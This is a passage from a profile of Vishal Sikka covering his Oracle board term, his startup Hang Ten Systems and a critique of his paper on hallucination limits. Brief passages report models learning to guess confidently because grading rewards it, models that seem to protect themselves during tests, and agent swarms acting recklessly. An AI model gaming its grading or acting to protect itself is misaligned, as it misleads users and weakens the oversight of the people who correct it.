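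A contract between Oracle and Vianai could explain Sikka's status, but the status alone does not prove that a contract existed. Oracle's rules required a committee of independent directors to approve any transaction over $120,000 between the company and a director.

Sikka's status also kept him off the board's four standing committees (finance and audit, executive pay, nominations and governance, and conflicts of interest), which admit only independent directors. The finance and audit committee also examines proposed acquisitions and investments before the full board does. The full board met only four times in the year to May 2024. Sikka therefore had less influence than most of the other outside directors.

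Oracle reported paying him $397,891 for that year, made up of the basic $52,500 cash fee and a stock award it valued at $345,391. James received the same total, the lowest of any outside director.

Sikka may never have received the stock, which made up 87% of the pay Oracle had reported for him. Oracle granted him 2,986 restricted stock units on 31 May 2024, to vest a year later if he was still a director. He left the board six and a half months before then, so he would have lost them unless Oracle made an exception.

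### When he left, and who still lists him

Sikka's term on Oracle's board ended at the annual meeting on 14 November 2024, just under five years after his appointment. Oracle had said that September that he and James would not stand for re-election, but gave no reason. It also cut the board from 15 seats to 13. Oracle's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2024) records that shareholders elected the 13 remaining candidates.

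Sikka is no longer an Oracle director, though some online biographies still list him as one. He is not among the 13 nominees in Oracle's proxy statement (2025) or on the company's undated *Board of Directors* web page. That page must be later than the proxy statement, because it lists two directors who were not nominees in 2025, Tomislav Mihaljevic of the Cleveland Clinic and Stephen Rusckowski, the former head of Quest Diagnostics.

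Sikka also joined the supervisory board of the German carmaker BMW in 2019 and became a non-executive director of the British drug company GSK in 2022. In June 2026 NewsX wrote as if his posts at BMW, GSK and Oracle were all in the past, but gave no dates.

### Oracle's work for OpenAI

Oracle has become a large supplier of computing power to OpenAI. It reported that at the end of its third financial quarter, in February 2026, it had signed contracts for $553 billion of work not yet delivered, which gives some idea of the scale of its AI business. The total was 325% higher than a year earlier, which implies it was then about $130 billion.

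The $553 billion covers all of Oracle's customers, so it is only an upper limit on what OpenAI has agreed to buy. Oracle attributed most of the latest quarter's $29 billion increase to large AI contracts.

Such contracts are expensive to fulfil because Oracle has to equip data centres with specialised chips before it can deliver the computing. Oracle said that for the latest ones, most customers would either pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. It still planned to raise up to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders in 2026, and raised $30 billion within days of announcing the plan.

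No known source connects Sikka with OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, and the dates make it unlikely that he had much to do with the largest ones. Oracle's undelivered work grew by about $423 billion in the year to February 2026, and he had left the board more than three months before that year began. Oracle could have made smaller agreements with OpenAI while he was a director, and he would probably have heard about them. He had also advised OpenAI, at least in name, but nobody involved has said that he introduced the two companies.

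### Hang Ten Systems

In June 2026 Sikka launched another company, Hang Ten Systems, in Palo Alto. It raised $32 million in seed funding, led by the Californian venture capital firm Mayfield. Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of the Saudi oil company, and a group of individual investors also took part. Yang, who had backed Vianai, joined the board, according to NewsX.

The name Hang Ten Systems comes from surfing. In a post quoted by Deccan Herald, Sikka compared AI to a huge wave and explained that to "hang ten" is to ride so well that you can stand at the front of the board with all ten toes over the edge. He wrote that he had seen people use AI to do in minutes what could take a team years, while far more people got nothing from it and often did harm.

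Sikka made a much more modest claim in Hang Ten's launch announcement, published by SVDaily, saying that a few companies were "building in days what used to take years". He gave no example for this claim or the earlier one about minutes, and both leave out the time a company spends deciding what it wants and checking what it gets.

Hang Ten differs from the Infosys that Sikka joined mainly in its approach to packaged software. Companies like SAP sell the same program to thousands of customers, and firms like Infosys charge to fit it to each one by adjusting its settings, writing additions, connecting it to the customer's other systems and testing the result. According to Hang Ten, AI has made code so cheap to write that a large company can now have software built for its own needs and changed continuously.

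A manufacturer might want two managers to approve every invoice above $10,000, including one from the factory that ordered the goods. In the older model, consultants would look for a suitable setting in the software package. If there was none, they would write an addition, connect it and test it, and they might have to retest it whenever the package changed. Infosys had bought Panaya to shorten work like this. With Hang Ten, an engineer would describe the rule to an AI system, which would write the code. The engineer would then test the code and put it into use.

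Hang Ten still needs people for this. It offers clients a "library" of reusable skills, presumably instructions that let an AI system repeat a type of task, and an "FDE Bench". FDEs, or forward-deployed engineers, work closely with a client and build software for it. In IT services, the bench usually means staff waiting for a project, as in the name of Sikka's Zero Bench programme at Infosys.

Lower coding costs weaken the case for packaged software but don't remove it. When a country changes its tax rules, SAP can update its program once for all its customers there. A company with its own software has to notice the change, or pay someone to, and then have the code rewritten and checked. Hang Ten says it will run the software as well as build it, so it would presumably take on much of this work, with a separate program to maintain for each client.

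If Hang Ten succeeds, large companies will need much less of what Sikka used to sell at SAP and Infosys.

A new company is better placed to try this than Infosys was, because it has almost no revenue to lose to automation. But it could face the same problem later, since competitors with similar AI can offer lower prices.

The established firms are also adopting these tools. NewsX noted that Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Accenture were investing heavily in AI services, and OpenAI had named Infosys as a partner two months before Hang Ten's launch. Starting from nothing may therefore be a bigger advantage for Hang Ten than its technology. Its $32 million in seed funding was little more than Infosys's average daily revenue during Sikka's last full financial year there.

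At launch, Hang Ten said it was working with Siemens Gamesa, which makes wind turbines, and Fresenius, a German healthcare group. NewsX also named Siemens Energy, but that company owns Siemens Gamesa, so the three names may represent only two customers. The size and results of the projects are not public, and a company this new is unlikely to have many results yet.

Most of the praise for Hang Ten comes from people with a stake in it. In *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (Chaddha and Sikka, 2026), Navin Chaddha of Mayfield wrote that he had known Sikka for 25 years and immediately wanted to back him. He also credited Sikka with building Infosys's AI platform and making bold bets on AI "years before it was obvious". Sikka did build the platform, but it earned Infosys very little while he was there.

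### What has become of Vianai

It is unclear whether Sikka still runs Vianai. In June 2026, NewsX described the company in the present tense as a maker of decision-making tools for large businesses. But Hang Ten's launch announcement introduced him as a former chief executive of Infosys and a former SAP board member, and did not mention Vianai. He had founded Vianai seven years earlier and raised nearly six times as much money for it as for Hang Ten.

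Sikka has probably moved his attention from Vianai to Hang Ten. The two businesses are different enough to explain the move, since Vianai sold software products and Hang Ten mainly sells software development. Starting a new company also means its investors don't have to share ownership with the people who put $190 million into Vianai.

How this affects Vianai's backers depends on arrangements neither company has made public. Yang's seat on Hang Ten's board suggests at least one of them is content. SoftBank, which led Vianai's largest known round, was not among the investors Hang Ten named at its launch.

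## What Sikka has argued about AI since 2019

Sikka made his most developed argument since leaving Infosys in a short paper he wrote with Varin Sikka of Stanford University while running Vianai. In *Hallucination Stations*, posted on 10 July 2025, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing and can't be relied on for tasks that need more. They wrote that a conversation with Manoj Modi of Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate, had inspired the work.

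### A limit on computing

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes one token at a time and runs a fixed sequence of calculations to choose each one. In a step called attention, it compares every token in the text with every other, so a text of N tokens needs about N × N comparisons. If the model represents each token as a list of d numbers, each comparison takes about d operations, and the total work grows in proportion to N² · d.

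Computer scientists write this as O(N² · d). The O means the formula describes how fast the work grows, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work, but a harder question of the same length takes no more work than an easy one. Sikka and Sikka measured this on a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed a number puzzle, the model ran exactly 109,243,372,873 operations.

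One of their examples is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose one AI agent proposes a route through 20 cities, and a second agent has to confirm that no shorter route exists. There are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 61 quadrillion. A prompt that lists the 190 distances between the cities might be 1,000 tokens long. The Llama model uses 3,072 numbers for each token, so the formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 × 3,072, or about 3 billion operations. To compare every route, the second agent would have to check about 20 million routes per operation, which is impossible, so it has to guess.

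They generalize from examples like this to a theorem that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task whose work grows with the cube of its size, or faster. They add that models can't reliably check answers to such tasks either, so a second agent can't be relied on to correct the first one's mistakes. The theorem's proof relies on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that no computer with less time can.

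### What the proof leaves open

The basic idea is right, since no fixed amount of computing can solve every problem. But the proof supports only a weaker theorem, and some of the examples don't work.

The formula poorly predicts how much computation a model does. For a 17-token prompt, N² · d is about 888,000, but the measured figure is 123,000 times larger. With a prompt that short, nearly all the computation comes from passing each token through the model's roughly three billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and very little comes from attention. The total is still finite, but nobody could use the formula to tell whether a particular question is too hard for a particular model.

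Matrix multiplication, another of their examples, falls inside the limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A prompt that includes the two million numbers in both grids has at least two million tokens, so N² alone is four trillion. The number of multiplications grows as the cube of the grid's width, but N² grows faster because the prompt gets longer too. Models often still get the product wrong, but the formula doesn't explain why.

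The travelling salesperson example works better, though not at 20 cities. Comparing every route is the slowest way to find the shortest one. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 solves 20 cities exactly in about 420 million steps, a seventh of the 3 billion operations in the example above. At 40 cities the same method needs nearly two quadrillion steps, while the prompt grows to only about 4,000 tokens, so the limit does apply. Whether a much faster method exists is a major unsolved question in mathematics.

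Sikka and Sikka also give the example of listing every string of a given length. With two tokens and a length of 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, which would take about 21 million tokens to write out. Even the largest models they mention can handle only about a million tokens at a time. They claim that a model can't count the strings either, but that only requires calculating 2^20.

Even where the limit applies, the model won't necessarily be wrong every time. Hartmanis and Stearns proved their result with a diagonal argument, constructing a problem on which every faster program fails for at least one input. The proof would hold even if a program failed on only one input in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a theoretical paper on similar proofs, argues for the claim in its title and warns against drawing practical conclusions from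 such theorems without careful interpretation.

The theorem also uses "hallucinate" in an unusual sense. Sikka and Sikka concede that a model may give the right answer by accident, but they count that as a hallucination too, because the model didn't carry out the task properly. A model could also say that a task is too large for it. People can tell without trying that listing 2 to the power of 60 strings is infeasible, and nothing in the proof prevents a model from recognizing this.

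### Longer reasoning, tools and checking

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate tokens before they answer. Sikka and Sikka had often heard it suggested that this removes the limit, but they wrote that "intuitively we don't believe" it does, and promised a more rigorous analysis. They argued that the model's basic operation is unchanged and that it can't write enough tokens to solve many complex tasks.

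The first reason is weak because the model does more computing with every token it writes, so the total depends on how much it is allowed to write as well as on the length of the prompt. The second is better. The paper cites Apple researchers who tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs is moved between pegs. Solving it takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and 1,048,575 with twenty. At five tokens a move, the solution for twenty discs would fill more than five million tokens.

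A person couldn't reliably write out a million moves either, but a program of about ten lines can print them all. A model that can write and run programs therefore avoids the limit, since it only has to work out the method and an ordinary computer does the rest. The program may contain a mistake, but that's a different problem from a shortage of computing.

The paper is inconsistent about how far its argument extends. It says that agents built on language models can't correctly carry out tasks beyond the limit, although most agents can run other software. Later it says that the work is about individual models, and that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". It also points to systems that combine a model with more rigorous software, such as AlphaGeometry2, which solves olympiad geometry problems, and Vianai's own. Sikka sells a remedy for the weakness he describes,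 which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to check its scope.

ServiceNow, an American company that sells software for automating office work, defended itself with a similar argument. Its executive Amit Zavery said the paper's conclusions didn't apply to its agents because they depended less on a language model, according to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*. The company called the model a small component of a product that drew on 20 years of experience and 80 billion workflows. Zavery was promoting a product too, and the number of past workflows doesn't show how often the agents are right. But his general point is consistent with what the Sikkas concede about combined systems.

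Sikka has given a good example of how much a model can do with tools. In a speech at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, he described a friend from Stanford who used an AI coding tool to rebuild a public online service alone in 14 days, after 15 engineers had taken nine months to build the original. Sikka put the gain at more than 250 times and added that his friend was a genius, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026). The comparison overstates the tool's contribution, since the friend already knew what the finished service should do. Still, the friend could hardly have done it if the limit made agents useless for complex work.

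The weakest part of the paper is its claim that checking an answer is often harder than finding it. This can be true, as when someone has to confirm that a route is the shortest of all. But Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, notes that checking a solution often takes far less computing than finding one. He gives the example of an AI that is right 90% of the time, which could be very valuable if its users can identify the 10% it gets wrong.

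Checking a matrix product can take far less computation than calculating it. To check a claimed product of two 1,000 by 1,000 grids, a program can multiply each side of the equation by a random column of numbers and compare the results. That takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. If the column consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so ten rounds with fresh columns would miss it at most once in 1,024. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test in the 1970s. Sikka and Sikka assume that checking would take as much computation as multiplying.

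Formal proof checkers rely on the same difference between finding an answer and checking it. Someone writes a proof in a strict language, and a small program tests each step against fixed rules. A model may search for a long time and make many mistakes, but the checker rejects any proof with a false step. It can't verify that the formal statement matches what the person meant. Some true answers may also have no proof short enough to check, and the Sikkas' warning still applies to those.

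### OpenAI's explanation of hallucination

Researchers at OpenAI explained hallucination differently in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also published in 2025. According to a follow-up note to *Sleeping Machines*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, they argue that developers train and test models in ways that reward a confident guess over "I don't know", so the models learn to guess.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and the model would score higher by answering "I don't know".

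The two explanations mostly cover different mistakes. Recalling a date of birth takes little computation, so the OpenAI account better explains why a model invents one. Changing how answers are graded wouldn't help a model find the shortest route through 40 cities, but it could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. The model could then avoid hallucinating, in the ordinary sense, even on tasks beyond its computational limit.

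Models were still making both sorts of mistake in 2026. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), published in May, suggested that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but people found the remaining errors harder to notice because the answers sounded so sure. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper from July, notes that even the most advanced models routinely hallucinate. It studies programs that must learn a language from examples and produce new, correct strings. Some languages become learnable only if the program may make mistakes at a certain rate, and for others every program can fail completely. These are limits on learning, so unlimited computing power would not remove them.

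### "Inherently hallucinatory"

Sikka makes a broader claim in public than in the paper. "Generative AI is inherently hallucinatory," he said at the India Today AI Summit on 18 February 2026, because it works with probabilities and picks the most likely next token, Business Today reported. He went further that week in an NDTV interview, *Best Way To Predict Future Is To Invent It*, saying that a model asked about Barack Obama's father doesn't know who Obama is or what a father is, and that "every response from an LLM is a hallucination".

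If every response is a hallucination, the word no longer separates true answers from false ones, which is the distinction users need. Generating an answer from probabilities doesn't make it false either. A model may give the right next word a probability of 99.9%, and a program that always picks the most likely token will normally give the same answer each time. Sikka's claim that a model has no built-in guarantee of being right is stronger. He told the India AI Impact Summit that hallucinations were one of the main obstacles to using AI in large companies, and that Vianai's software sat above the language model to ensure correctness.

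He also thinks the current design of large language models wastes energy. He compared a 720-megawatt data centre under construction near his home in California with a person, who runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain and nervous system use 15 to 20. By his figures, the data centre would use as much power as 7.2 million people, but it would also serve many users at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much energy one answer takes. The New Indian Express' *Current LLM architecture is unsustainable, says Vishal Sikka* reports his view that something else will have to replace today's models.

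### Regulation

Sikka favours regulating AI. At the India Today summit he said that the audience trusted the roof above them because of regulation, and that the law regulates even barbers. "You better believe it should be regulated," he said of AI. He thought hallucination created a need for safety rules and a duty of care, and he praised the Indian government's firm stand.

The reports of these remarks don't specify what he would require of AI companies. Building inspectors can enforce the rules about roofs in his comparison because engineers know how to calculate what a roof will bear, and regulators would need comparable tests for AI before they could enforce rules on it. The day after these remarks, Sikka told the other summit that "swarms of agents can be made to do completely reckless things" and that nobody yet had ways to understand or deal with this. He called safety an "existential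 issue" and argued that people had made nuclear power safe over 80 years and must do the same with AI.

### The $200 billion gap

Sikka also doubted in February 2026 that the AI boom was paying for itself. In Business Today's *Is AI a bubble?* (2026), he put spending on AI chips and related infrastructure at $750 billion to $800 billion a year. To recover $800 billion over four years, companies would have to earn $200 billion a year. He put OpenAI's revenue at $15 billion to $20 billion and blamed the gap on a lack of useful applications.

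The $200 billion is the total revenue needed, so the gap is smaller. OpenAI's revenue alone would reduce it to about $180 billion, other companies sell AI too, and OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since then. But Sikka's method understates the problem, because he said that companies were spending $800 billion every year. Recovering a second year's spending would take another $200 billion a year, and by the fourth year the total would reach $800 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit.

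Others had made the argument before Sikka. In September 2023, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked where all the revenue was, and found a "$125B hole" for each year of spending at the rate of the time. He repeated the calculation in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* and got a much larger result. An economist was still raising a similar doubt in August 2026, arguing in Fortune's *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* that investors were funding the industry's profits.

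A shortage of revenue would hurt investors, but it wouldn't prove that the technology doesn't work. Sikka seems to agree, since he has doubts about the spending but also tells stories of enormous gains for people who use AI well.

### The warnings of extinction

In September 2026, Sikka dismissed the idea that AI could end humanity as "nonsense". Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (20 September 2026) presents this as his response to growing warnings of doom. He noted that people in elite frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI, were making these statements, and said, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is".

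Some of them had given their reasons that month. According to Business Today's *'Sher aaya, sher aaya'*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest, said that people were building AI while privately believing it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement, or AI systems helping to build better ones, was "starting to happen across the industry". If each generation arrives faster than the last, people have less time to check whether it is safe. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, and coordination between companies and between countries.

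Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL, another Indian IT services company, was blunter than Sikka about motives. In Business Today's report, he compared the warnings to the story of the boy who kept shouting that a lion had come, and attributed them to firms with trillion-dollar valuations to protect. He thought these firms were calling for a slowdown as an excuse for failing to deliver what they had promised. That might explain a chief executive's warnings, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon's. According to an NDTV report that month, he left before his Anthropic shares had vested, which suggests he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

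Sikka's technical views only partly support his dismissal. In February he told NDTV that models which seem to protect themselves during tests are copying patterns from their training data and don't understand what self-protection means. He may be right, but an agent that copies such behaviour while controlling a computer can do the same damage as one that understands it. The limit on computing doesn't settle the matter either, since people have built nuclear weapons even though they can't find the shortest route through 40 cities in their heads.

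He had sounded more worried in February, when he called safety existential and told NDTV that giving AI agents control of computer or messaging systems at great speed and scale could be catastrophic. The two positions are compatible if he expects serious harm, perhaps from people who misuse AI, but not the death of everyone. Still, it is hard to see how he could rule that out, since he had also said that nobody yet understood how to deal with swarms of agents.

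### Openness

Sikka still believes, as he did when he made openness a condition of supporting OpenAI in 2015, that a few specialists should not control AI. When he launched Vianai in 2019, he told Knowledge at Wharton that he wanted tens of millions of people to be able to build intelligent systems. In 2026 he told NDTV it was "complete nonsense" that God had meant only "a chosen few" to dictate how AI works. According to NDTV Profit's *'Current Gen AI Is Inherently Hallucinatory'*, he estimated that only 1,000 to 1,100 people worked in frontier labs and that 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people could operate an AI application. The second figure is far too low to count everyone who uses chatbots, so he probably meant people who can build with AI.

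His approach to preventing that control has changed. In 2015 he relied on shared research. In 2026 he talked about education and "guardrails", and argued that India should build every layer of AI technology itself, learning from foreign companies where their work fitted its own rules. Such a programme could be open or closed. He had also changed how he used nuclear power as an example. In 2015 it was a complex system that people trust because they understand it, but by 2026 it was a dangerous one that people had made safe through decades of strict control.
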